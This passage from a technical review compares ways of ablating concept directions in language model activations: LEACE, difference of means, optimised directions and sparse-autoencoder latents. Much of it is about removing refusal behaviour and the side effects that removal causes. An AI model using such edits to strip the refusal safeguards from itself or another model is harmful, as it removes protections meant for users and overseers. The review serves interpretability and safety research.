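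Any edit that turns d into zero meets this condition, including ablating the difference of means. LEACE meets it with the smallest mean squared change among edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a standard way of erasing a concept with a steering vector is a special case of LEACE, in which the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. The further real activations are from that mean and covariance, the more the two methods can differ.

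*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when two sets have equal means, a linear score can still rank members of one above members of the other. Suppose that after an edit, every activation in set A has a value of 0, while set B has nine values of 1 for every value of −9. Both means are 0, yet a random member of B scores higher than a random member of A 90% of the time. If the sets are the same size, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the activations correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss.

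Behaviour can also continue to depend on a concept after it is erased. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, on short biographies, and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised the difference to 0.158, even though no linear predictor could still detect gender. Accuracy fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and recovered to 78.1% with retraining.

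The guarantee applies only to the kind of data, the token position and the layer used to fit the edit, and the difference in means usually changes direction between layers. Belrose and colleagues erase a concept from a whole network one layer at a time, from first to last, fitting LEACE at each layer to activations that already reflect the earlier edits. Fitting every layer on the unedited model could fail because each edit changes the input to later layers.

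### Estimating the covariance

The difference of means requires only two averages. The ideal probe and LEACE also need S, which is much harder to estimate. With 128 prompts in each set and activations of 3,584 entries, as in Gemma 2 9B, the estimated S has no inverse. A probe can then separate the training prompts perfectly using accidental differences between them. LEACE would still make the two means equal on those prompts, but its estimate of how much to subtract could be badly wrong on new ones. Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE to language models with samples of about 4.2 million tokens, far more data than most refusal studies use.

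The usual remedy for a probe is a penalty on large weights, which moves it from S⁻¹d towards d. One common version adds a number λ to each diagonal entry of S before inverting it. In the caution example, this has a large effect on what ablating the probe direction leaves behind:

| λ | Probe direction | Mean gap left after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.78, −0.62) | 62% |
| 1 | (0.93, −0.37) | 37% |
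| 10 | (1.00, −0.07) | 7% |

Two researchers with the same activations could remove quite different directions if they trained their linear probes with different regularization penalties. A report that describes a direction as "the weights of a linear probe" therefore also needs to give the penalty.

Good classification with few examples doesn't show that ablating a probe's direction would be specific, either. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With one to ten positive examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a probe ranks examples, by about 0.05. The gain nearly vanished with 50 to 150 positive examples. These results concern detection only. A probe can rank examples well using features that are only correlated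 with the target, and ablating its direction would remove some of those features too.

### How much damage the correction avoids

The clearest evidence that allowing for correlations reduces damage comes from grammar. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, at every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. As a control, they removed a random subspace (a set of directions) of the same size. The table gives the loss on ordinary text for three of the models, in bits per byte:

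| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE and SAL both remove all the linear information about parts of speech, so the extra loss with SAL probably comes from damage to other information. But SAL lacks LEACE's correction for the mean, so the difference isn't due entirely to correlations.

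Even LEACE did severe damage here. The edited 12B model did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which would score 2.66 on the text used for Pythia. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on parts of speech, which is plausible, since almost every word has one. The experiment can't separate the loss LEACE causes by removing the target from the loss it causes through other damage. They call for tests on much narrower concepts, and refusal would be one.

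### A worst-case argument for the difference of means

The labels in a contrast may not match the concept a model uses. For example, a researcher might sort prompts by whether they call for caution, while the model represents something closer to "risk to health". In an EleutherAI blog post, Belrose argues that the difference of means is the safest direction to add in this situation.

The argument assumes that the model reads its own concept linearly, as β·x plus a constant, where β is an unknown vector. It also assumes that this reading predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess. The loss must be convex, and as the reading rises, it must fall for positive examples and rise for negative ones. Belrose shows that β·d must then be positive. Conversely, any β for which β·d is positive meets the assumptions after suitable rescaling and shifting.

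Adding a unit vector u to an activation changes the reading by β·u. This change is positive for every permitted β if u points along d. For any other direction of u, some permitted β makes the change negative, with a magnitude that can be arbitrarily large.

In the caution example, suppose the model's β is (1, 2), which is permitted because β·d is 1. Adding the probe direction (0.78, −0.62) changes the reading by 0.78 − 1.25, or −0.47. An edit intended to make the model more cautious would make it less cautious, even though the probe is the better classifier.

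The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, which could be tiny, and it applies to adding a vector, not ablating one. A similar result for ablation follows from the theorem behind LEACE. Removing d makes the average of β·x the same in both sets for every β, and d is the only single direction whose removal does this.

Neither result limits collateral damage, because d still contains any unwanted difference between the two sets of prompts, such as length.

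An even smaller edit can make the means equal if you know which set each activation belongs to. A second post by EleutherAI shows that, when the sets are the same size, this edit shifts each activation by half the gap between the means, towards the other set. In the caution example, the mean squared change would be only 0.25. But the edit requires a correct label for every prompt, and EleutherAI warns that it can make the concept easier for a nonlinear model to detect, because the shift depends on the label.

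### Early comparisons on true and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark compared similar directions on simple true and false statements. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, their basic probe used the difference of means, and a second version multiplied it by an inverse covariance matrix, as the ideal probe does. EleutherAI reports that Marks and Tegmark changed a model's behaviour effectively by adding vectors along the difference of means, and that probes along this direction remained unusually accurate when the type of data changed.

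Belrose's post does not explain the second result, but one possible explanation is that correlations vary between datasets. The probe in the caution example subtracts 0.8 times the second entry because the two entries rise together. If they moved in opposite directions in a new dataset, with a correlation of −0.8, this subtraction would add noise instead of cancelling it. The probe's accuracy would fall from 80% to 62%, while using the first entry alone would still give 69%.

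This counts in favour of the difference of means, since people use an edited model on text unlike the contrast prompts, but it doesn't test ablation. AxBench (2025), a later benchmark of steering methods, has the same limitation, because a method that steers well can still remove the wrong part of an activation.

### Tests on refusal

LEACE has done worse on refusal itself than the theory might suggest. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) tried to control refusal in ten models so that one setting would have the same effect on harmful and harmless prompts. They report that LEACE brought no improvement in preliminary experiments and was often detrimental. They mention these tests only briefly, but Belrose also helped develop LEACE, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause.

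The place where each edit leaves the activations may be part of the explanation. Suppose that harmless prompts average 5 units along the refusal direction and harmful ones average 9:

| Edit | Harmless average after | Harmful average after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE, with sets of equal size | 7 | 7 |
| Moving every activation to the harmless average | 5 | 5 |

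LEACE moves harmless prompts halfway towards harmful ones. That makes sense if the aim is to hide the difference between them, but it could make a model refuse more harmless requests. Directional ablation sets both averages to zero, although neither kind of prompt is normally near zero.

Marshall and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary reference point, and that ablation can leave activations with values that have no meaning in the model. Their method removes the component along the mean gap and then restores its average value on harmless prompts, as in the last row. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, ordinary ablation produced nonsense and the corrected edit produced coherent text. The reference point can therefore matter a great deal in one unusual model, but the benefit is likely to be smaller in transformers, where ablation usually leaves text fluent.

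LEACE also equalizes only the averages. In the caution example, it leaves the activation at (0.8, 1.0) unchanged. If later layers respond to the first entry without allowing for the topic, the model will still add its warning. LEACE is therefore the more specific edit only if later layers extract the concept roughly as an ideal probe would.

### Optimising the direction for its effects

The methods so far compute a direction from activations, and its effects are measured afterward. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, search for a direction that has the desired effects. They start with a random vector and adjust it step by step to reduce a loss with three terms. The first term encourages the model to answer harmful requests when the direction is ablated, and the second encourages it to refuse harmless requests when the direction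 is added. The third, the retain loss, is the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models on harmless requests, averaged over about 30 tokens. The 2024 study used KL divergence only to reject candidate directions, and measured it at a single token.

The optimised direction and the difference of means reduced refusals about equally when ablated. Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, their success rates on the main test differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. Their effects on TruthfulQA differed more. These are the falls in score, in points:

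| Model | Difference of means | Optimised direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The optimised direction lowered TruthfulQA scores less in every model, reducing the fall by 40% on average. If the fall were simply a result of removing refusal, an equally successful edit should have lowered the scores just as much. At least part of the usual fall therefore seems to come from the choice of direction.

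The results on other benchmarks are less clear. Wollschläger and colleagues compare the size of the changes on ARC, GSM8K and MMLU in six of the models. The optimised direction caused the smaller change in 14 of 18 cases, but most of the differences were around one point or less. Some of the changes were improvements, which also count as side effects in this comparison. The two Gemma models scored only 30.5% and 34.8% on MMLU before the edit, where guessing gives 25%, so they had little room to fall.

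That comparison leaves out Qwen 2.5 3B, whose scores appear in a fuller table. In this model, the optimised direction lowered ARC by 1.2 points and GSM8K by 1.7, while the difference of means lowered them by 0.1 and 0.9. Averaged over all four benchmarks, the optimised direction lowered the scores slightly more, by 1.4 points compared with 1.0.

### Setting the trade-off

Wollschläger and colleagues varied the weight on the retain loss in the same 3B model. Raising it reduced the damage to benchmark scores and at first lowered success only slightly, but beyond a certain point success dropped sharply. With several of the weights they tried, the optimised method beat the difference of means on both measures, though with the standard setting it did not.

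The weight is another extraction setting. Researchers who choose it by comparing benchmark scores should measure the damage on other tests, because those benchmarks no longer provide an independent check.

The retain loss also protects only the behaviour its prompts cover, which here is responding to ordinary harmless instructions. The improvement on TruthfulQA is encouraging because TruthfulQA wasn't part of the loss. But the study didn't test sycophancy, moral judgement or political views, some of which changed the most in Siu and colleagues' experiments. A direction that changes little on everyday requests could still do damage in those areas.

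Optimisation makes the direction harder to interpret, too. A difference of means is computed from two sets of prompts, which others can inspect for unwanted differences. An optimised direction is selected for its score, and may combine several features related only by their effect on the loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, an extension of LEACE that makes a similar trade with a formula instead of a search. It removes the linear information about one concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label, so a researcher still has to choose what the edit should protect.

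### Many directions can control refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues found that whole regions of directions control refusal. Optimisation from a random start therefore need not arrive at the difference of means, so the choice of method can matter. They searched for cones, which are sets of directions formed by mixing a few perpendicular vectors in non-negative proportions. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which ablating the sampled directions generally reduced refusals. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and did so faster in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones.

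The vectors at the edges of a cone are orthogonal, so ablating one leaves an activation's component along another unchanged. This holds only where the edit is made, because later layers compute their outputs from edited inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a direction orthogonal to the difference of means. Ablating it made activations in later layers point less strongly along the difference of means as well, and ablating the difference of means had the same effect on the optimised direction.

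They therefore propose a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. By adding this requirement to the loss, they found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of one another. Each still reduced refusals more than a random direction did, though those found later had less effect.

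An edit can change behaviour while leaving most of the mean gap in place, which complicates the case for removing the whole gap. Ablating a probe direction leaves 62% of the gap, but that doesn't mean 62% of the behaviour remains.

These results also don't show that a model has five separate mechanisms for refusal. Optimisation finds vectors whose removal changes the output, and some of them may work by disrupting a step that refusal happens to depend on. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They can't rule out other regions that their search missed.

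## Using sparse-autoencoder features as directions

The methods above start from a behaviour and compute a direction for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from ordinary text, and researchers then pick the ones that seem to match the behaviour. Many of these directions come with a short description, such as "apologies" or "legal advice". Removing one is more precise than removing a difference of means only if the description is right and the removal affects what it describes.

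### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a value z for each of its latents, most of which come out as zero. A latent with a value above zero is said to fire. Each latent also has a fixed direction v, its written direction. The decoder multiplies every written direction by its latent's value and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b:

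x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while keeping the number of firing latents small. The SAE in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, represents each activation of 2,048 entries with 50 of its 32,768 latents. As Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, this training rewards accuracy and sparsity. It doesn't reward latents for matching concepts that people have names for.

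The reconstruction is never perfect. The part of x that it misses, e = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

Suppose an activation has two entries, x = (3, 2), and b is zero. One latent fires on medical topics and has decoder direction (1, 0), while another fires on warnings and has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder gives them values of 1.5 and 2, the reconstruction is (2.7, 1.6) and the error is (0.3, 0.4).

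### Zeroing a latent or projecting out its direction

To switch off latent j, one can set its value to zero and leave everything else alone:

x' = x − zⱼvⱼ

One can also treat the written direction as an ablation direction and apply the usual formula, which subtracts vⱼ(vⱼ·x). The two edits look similar but can differ a good deal. The table applies them to the activation above and to (2, 0), which has a medical topic and no warning:

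| Edit | Medical topic with a warning | Medical topic, no warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Zeroing the warning latent | (1.8, 0.4) | (2, 0) |
| Projecting out its direction | (0.96, −0.72) | (1.28, −0.96) |

Zeroing subtracts the warning latent's value, which is 2 in the left column. Projection subtracts the dot product, which is 3.4 rather than 2 because the medical latent and the reconstruction error also have components along the warning direction. In the right column the warning latent doesn't fire, so zeroing has no effect, but projection still changes the activation.

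Zeroing is therefore more selective in principle, but it also misses more, since it does nothing where the encoder fails to detect the concept. Even a latent that seldom fires can affect ordinary text. If it fires on 1% of ordinary tokens, independently, the chance that it fires at least once in a 300-token reply is 95%.

Projection can be built into the model's weights, but zeroing the latent requires running the encoder alongside the model, because the encoder computes whether the latent fires at each token.

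Some studies change latents in other ways. Clamping sets a latent to a high constant, which adds its direction even at tokens where the latent would have been inactive. Multiplying the latent's value by a negative number affects only tokens where it fires, but pushes the activation past zero in the opposite direction.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

A simple way to implement the zeroing edit is to encode the activation, set the latent to zero, decode, and pass the result to the next layer. This also deletes the reconstruction error. In the example, the activation would become (1.5, 0) instead of (1.8, 0.4). The error contains everything the SAE failed to represent, and the model may need some of it, so any damage could come from removing the error rather than from zeroing the latent.

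Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back, which gives the formula x − zⱼvⱼ above. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, use this edit in one experiment. In another, they run the model on reconstructions throughout and compare reconstructions with and without the latent. Both designs isolate the latent, but the ablation Joad and colleagues describe in their SAE analysis doesn't, because it replaces the original activation with the decoded one.

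Keeping the error doesn't guarantee that the edited activation is one the model could produce naturally. One control for this is to zero other latents. For each target set, Hoang and colleagues chose 20 random sets matched for size and for how often and how strongly the latents fire. In a word-classification task, zeroing nine target latents in Gemma 2 2B cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing the matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. Matching matters because most latents are silent on any given token, and zeroing silent latents would leave accuracy unchanged even if the damage weren't specific to the target latents.

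### Four ways to choose latents

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Activation difference | How much more often or more strongly a latent fires on one prompt set than on the other |
| Similarity | The cosine between the written direction and an existing ablation direction |
| Attribution | The estimated change in the model's output if one edits the latent |
| Label | A description, usually by a language model, of the texts where the latent fires most |

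Attribution uses the gradient g, which measures how fast an output (such as the log-probability of a word) changes as each entry of the activation changes. Zeroing latent j at a token moves the activation there by −zⱼvⱼ, so the estimated effect on the output is −zⱼ(vⱼ·g). If the latent has a value of 2 and the output rises by 0.1 for each unit along vⱼ, the estimate is −0.2. One backward pass gives the estimate for every latent on a prompt, which takes far less compute than zeroing them one by one.

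Activation differences and labels depend only on when a latent fires. They involve no estimate of what happens when someone removes it.

### Do the scores predict what an edit does?

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how far these two kinds of evidence agree. They used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a public SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks had short, checkable answers, such as capital cities, antonyms and sums. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on up to 1,755 other prompts.

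An activation score ranks latents but doesn't predict how much the output will change. Guo and colleagues therefore fitted a linear probe that predicts the log-probability of the answer from the activation's component along a latent's written direction at the last token. The probe's slope gives a predicted effect, which they compared with the gradient estimate and with real edits:

| Model | Median real steering effect, as a share of the probe's prediction | Ablations where the gradient had the right sign | Ablations where the probe had the right sign |
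|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.76% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.37% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34% | 97% | 35% |

The actual effects of small steering steps were 130 to 400 times smaller than the probe implied, but they matched the gradient estimates almost exactly. This part of the test used the latents with the largest probe slopes, so it may overstate the probe's error on a typical latent.

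The probe also predicts signs better than its accuracy suggests. Random guesses of positive or negative would be right half the time, but the probe predicts zero whenever a latent fires only at earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Averaging over all positions removed most of this problem, but the averaged probes still overstated the effects overall.

A simple example from the paper shows that a good predictor can be a poor guide to editing. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly, but changing that entry alone doesn't affect the output. This is the earlier distinction between filters and patterns, with the added problem that an edit can move an activation in ways no natural prompt does.

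The gap affects which latents a researcher would choose. The gradient estimate picked the latent with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, the probe in one, and a more elaborate activation-based score in three. In one example, chosen after the main analysis, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Zeroing the latent that the activation-based score ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the one it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

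Gradient estimates are accurate for small changes, but for most latents they became inaccurate when the steering step reached five times the latent's highest observed activation. More importantly for specificity, Guo and colleagues measured effects only on the intended answer, and a latent with a large effect there may also have large effects elsewhere. None of the tasks involved refusal, which extends over a whole reply.

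### Latents for harm and latents for refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Attribution alone did poorly, which they put down to its reliance on the first word of the reply. Similarity to the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma. Shortlisting latents by similarity and then ranking the shortlist by attribution worked best. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that this method inherits any fault in the refusal direction. They also chose latents using the same prompts they tested on, so the comparison doesn't show how well the chosen latents would work on new prompts.

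Their edit multiplied the chosen latents by a negative number. It raised the loss on ordinary text about as much as directional ablation did. Reasoning scores fell only slightly, except for Llama's on ARC. So the edit shows no clear gain in specificity over removing a single direction.

Yeo and colleagues then chose latents separately for seven categories of harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's set. Suppressing these common latents reduced refusals more than suppressing the category-specific latents, which had little effect in Llama. They infer that the common latents represent refusal and the category-specific latents represent kinds of harm.

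One experiment tested whether harm latents drive refusal latents by suppressing the harm latents and measuring the refusal latents at the end of the chat template. The suppression reduced the activity of the refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of latents 100 times larger reduced it by 5% and 19%, respectively. Suppressing the harm latents also lowered the probability that the reply would start with "I" much more than suppressing the random sets did.

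This is good evidence of a connection, and it fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harm and refusal at different token positions. But the latents' labels are less certain. A latent for harm in general would also appear in all seven sets, so some of the "refusal" latents could represent harm. Editing those latents might still impair a model's ability to recognise harmful text, which Yeo and colleagues didn't test.

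### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues looked for latents behind all 11 of their refusal categories. At the token just before the reply, they measured how often each latent fired on refused harmful prompts and subtracted how often it fired on answered harmless ones. They kept the ten latents with the highest scores in each category.

A small core of latents recurred across the categories. Most others appeared in only one or a few categories and tended to go with a style or subject, such as a terse "I don't understand" or a legal disclaimer. Removing one category's latents while sparing the core might therefore make an edit more specific. It is unclear whether this would work, because the common latents mattered most for refusal in Yeo and colleagues' experiments.

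Averaging the written directions of a category's ten refusal latents gives a single vector, but steering with these vectors caused refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of harmful prompts and 65% to 100% of harmless ones. With the vector for help with crimes, Llama refused 98% of harmless prompts and only 59% of harmful ones.

Joad and colleagues also rebuilt part of each prompt's activation from the refusal latents alone and compared the result with that category's difference of means. The average cosine similarities ranged from 0.85 to 0.97. At 0.95, projecting out one direction removes 90% of an activation's component along the other. Projecting out such a combination of latents would therefore be nearly the same edit as ordinary directional ablation, and would affect most of the same unwanted features.

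### The cost of amplifying one latent

The best-known measurements of collateral damage from a refusal latent concern adding refusals instead of removing them. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the model's sixth layer and collected the latents that fired during one refusal, which numbered fewer than 100. After testing candidates on 250 prompts, they chose one latent and clamped it to 10 or 12. These are the results in percent, with refusal rates from the WildGuard test set:

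| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 | 65.0 |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 | 67.2 |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 60.1 |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 53.8 |

At the higher setting, the model lost more than half of its GSM8K score, and its MMLU score fell to within 11 points of guessing. The steered model had become much more likely to choose option C. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the losses. The edit also kept the reconstruction error, so a missing error term can't explain them either. A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B lowered MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1%.

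O'Brien and colleagues first suspected that refusal is entangled with general ability. They tested this by clamping another latent active in the same refusal, which seemed to represent Western philosophy. General ability scores fell as well, in some cases further than with the refusal latent, and the model claimed that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come largely from clamping itself.

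Clamping is a much cruder edit than zeroing because it adds a large vector at every token, so these losses don't predict how much zeroing the same latent would hurt performance. But they show that editing a single latent out of 24,576 can damage unrelated abilities, even when the latent has a plausible interpretation.

### Comparisons with simpler edits

*From Latents to Wires* compares directional ablation with switching off selected parts of the model, such as attention heads. It selects them by estimating how strongly each part pushes the output towards words that express the target. Despite the title, this method doesn't use SAE latents, but the comparison is still useful because it tests whether switching off many small parts does less damage than removing one direction.

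When the target was refusals of fictional adult content, directional ablation kept benchmark scores near their original level in all three configurations. The component edit lowered IFEval by 23 points in Qwen, by 17 in GLM with reasoning off and by about 5 with reasoning on. These losses remained after a second stage that switches some parts back on to recover lost abilities. The edited models passed all ten general-ability prompts used to guide that stage, so this small test set did not detect even the 23-point loss. Some of the difference between the methods may reflect how thoroughly each removed refusals, because directional ablation left an occasional refusal with reasoning off.

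One benchmark directly compares SAE latents with a difference of means on a harmless target, the language of a model's replies. In this benchmark, cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, steering Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary difference of means scored 84.5 for language and relevance combined, while a difference of means over SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

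### What a label leaves out

A latent's label is a guess based on the texts where the latent fires most strongly. Lamsiyah and colleagues count the label as weak evidence if it rests only on chosen examples. It is stronger evidence if it predicts where the latent will fire in new text, and stronger still if it holds up when tested on similar texts that don't fit the label. A latent labelled "medical warnings" should fire on "see a doctor if the pain continues" but not on a sentence about a dashboard warning light or a doctor on holiday.

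The label can also depend on which prompts a researcher uses. In Joad and colleagues' analysis, the descriptions of several shared latents were about harm when the examples came from one dataset and about the model's limitations when they came from another.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* breaks a refusal direction into latents and finds that most of them relate to style, including hedging, official language, polite phrasing, first-person statements and apologies. Only one of the latents produces the opening word through which the direction affects refusal. Zeroing the whole group to remove refusal could also change how the model writes a letter of complaint or an apology to a friend.

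Even a correct label describes only when a latent fires, not what removing it does. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared how the model's next-word scores changed. Few latents had one consistent effect. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, usually had effects along several directions. Latents that support copying or rule-following had mostly scattered effects, presumably because the right output depends on what the model is copying.

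An SAE may also have no single latent for the concept. In splitting, several latents share it. Caution, for example, might be spread across latents for medical warnings, legal disclaimers and financial risk, so zeroing one would leave the others. In absorption, a specialised latent fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. A general "warnings" latent might not fire on "see a doctor" because a latent for that phrase fires instead. Zeroing the general latent would then miss medical warnings, despite its label. Joad and colleagues also cite work on refusal latents that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed, so the latents that fire in the unedited model may not include all the relevant ones.

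### Dependence on the SAE's training

Two SAEs trained on the same model can give different latents for the same behaviour. Hoang and colleagues compared three SAE designs at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the same rule to choose latents for a task about made-up words. Zeroing the 78 latents chosen from one design lowered accuracy to 71.3%, while zeroing the 20 chosen from another lowered it to 17.9%.

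The features an SAE learns also depend on its random initialization. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs several times on the same data and ranked the latents by importance, measured by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents drawn at random.

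They trace this to a few entries of the activation that take enormous values, so that nearly all the variance lies along one direction. Many combinations of latents can rebuild that direction equally well, and each run settles on a different one. The latents in a combination partly cancel each other out, so zeroing one leaves the others unbalanced, and the resulting damage can be mistaken for evidence that the latent is important.

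The same imbalance distorts explained variance, the usual measure of an SAE's quality. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Any information about refusal in that 33% would be in the reconstruction error, which editing latents does not change.

The problem varies by model. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which several of the refusal studies used, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents had a counterpart, compared with 56% in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-2, a small penalty on large latent values raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the outcome depends heavily on how the SAE is trained.

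Delisle and Tan count two latents as counterparts if the directions they write have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. If the similarity is exactly 0.7, the ablation formula implies that projecting out one direction leaves 51% of an activation's component along the other when the activation lies entirely along that other direction. Matching latents from two SAEs can therefore give noticeably different edits. A report on a latent-based edit should name the SAE and the latents, and repeating the edit with an SAE from another training run would show how much of the result comes from the model rather than the particular SAE.

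## Removing unwanted components from the direction

Before ablating a direction, a researcher can correct it or change how the edit uses it, whichever method produced it. The corrections below deal with overlap between the direction and something the edit should leave alone, such as the part of an activation that is common to all text, a second behaviour, or a skill like mathematics.

### The part shared with all text

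Most activations lie far from zero and point in roughly the same direction, whatever the text is about. In three models, Dang and Ngo found a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.99 between the average direction of harmless activations at the last layer and the average of all activations there.

Suppose the average harmless activation has length 100 and its cosine with the ablation direction r is 0.1. The dot product r·x is then about 10 for a typical harmless input. If prompts that produce the target behaviour differ from harmless ones by 4 units along r, their average dot product is about 14. Ablation removes about 10 units along r from every input, including those unrelated to the target behaviour, to eliminate a difference of 4.

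A small difference between the two prompt sets can produce an overlap of 0.1. The difference of means in this example has length 4, so 0.4 of it lies along the shared part. The shared part is 100 units long, so its size needs to differ by only 0.4% between the two sets.

### Measuring from the harmless mean

The affine correction, which Marshall and colleagues proposed because zero is an arbitrary reference point, measures each activation from the harmless mean m instead:

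x' = x − r(r·(x − m))

This is ordinary ablation followed by adding back r(r·m), which is 10 units in the example. The harmless average stays at 10, and the target average falls from 14 to 10.

The full version adds a multiple of the unscaled difference of means, so a setting of 0 gives the harmless average and a setting of 1 gives the harmful one. In Llama 3 8B, control was most consistent at about −0.5 and 1.5 rather than at 0 and 1, so matching the averages evidently didn't fully determine what the model did.

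The correction preserves only the average position of harmless inputs along r. Harmless inputs at 7 or 13 units also end up at 10, so the edit still erases their ordinary variation. The reference point may also be wrong for some tokens. Marshall and colleagues extract their vectors at the end of the prompt but edit every token at the chosen layer, and tokens in the middle of a reply may have a different average. An edit at every layer would need a separate mean for each layer, since activations change with depth.

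Their main evidence concerns control over refusal in ten models, which doesn't show how much the edit changes other text. They also inspected the activations of the recurrent model that produced nonsense under plain ablation, and found that the edit was far stronger in that model than in Llama 2. A large shared component would make the edit stronger in this way.

### Taking the shared part out of the direction

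Dang and Ngo change the direction instead of the reference point. Let m̂ be a vector of length one along the harmless mean. They compute

c = r − m̂(m̂·r)

then rescale c to length one and ablate it. Because c is perpendicular to the harmless mean, the average harmless activation has nothing to lose. The cost is that any real difference between the prompt sets along the shared part stays in place. In the example, measured in units:

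| Edit | Taken from harmless average | Taken from target average | Difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| Affine correction | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ablating c | 0 | 3.98 | 0.4 |

At an overlap of 0.47, the highest that Dang and Ngo measured, c would still capture 88% of the difference between the sets.

The two corrections have almost the same effect on the averages, but their effects on individual inputs can differ. For example, if a harmless input is typical except that its shared part is 130 units long instead of 100, the affine correction removes 3 units from it, nearly as much as the whole difference between the prompt sets, while ablating c removes nothing.

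### Effects on harmless answers

Because only normalisation and token scoring follow the last layer, Dang and Ngo could work out exactly what ablation does there. Apart from an overall rescaling, ablation changes the token scores by a fixed pattern multiplied by the cosine between the activation and the direction. If the direction overlaps with the shared part, the pattern affects ordinary text too. Weakening the edit reduces this side effect and the intended effect in the same proportion.

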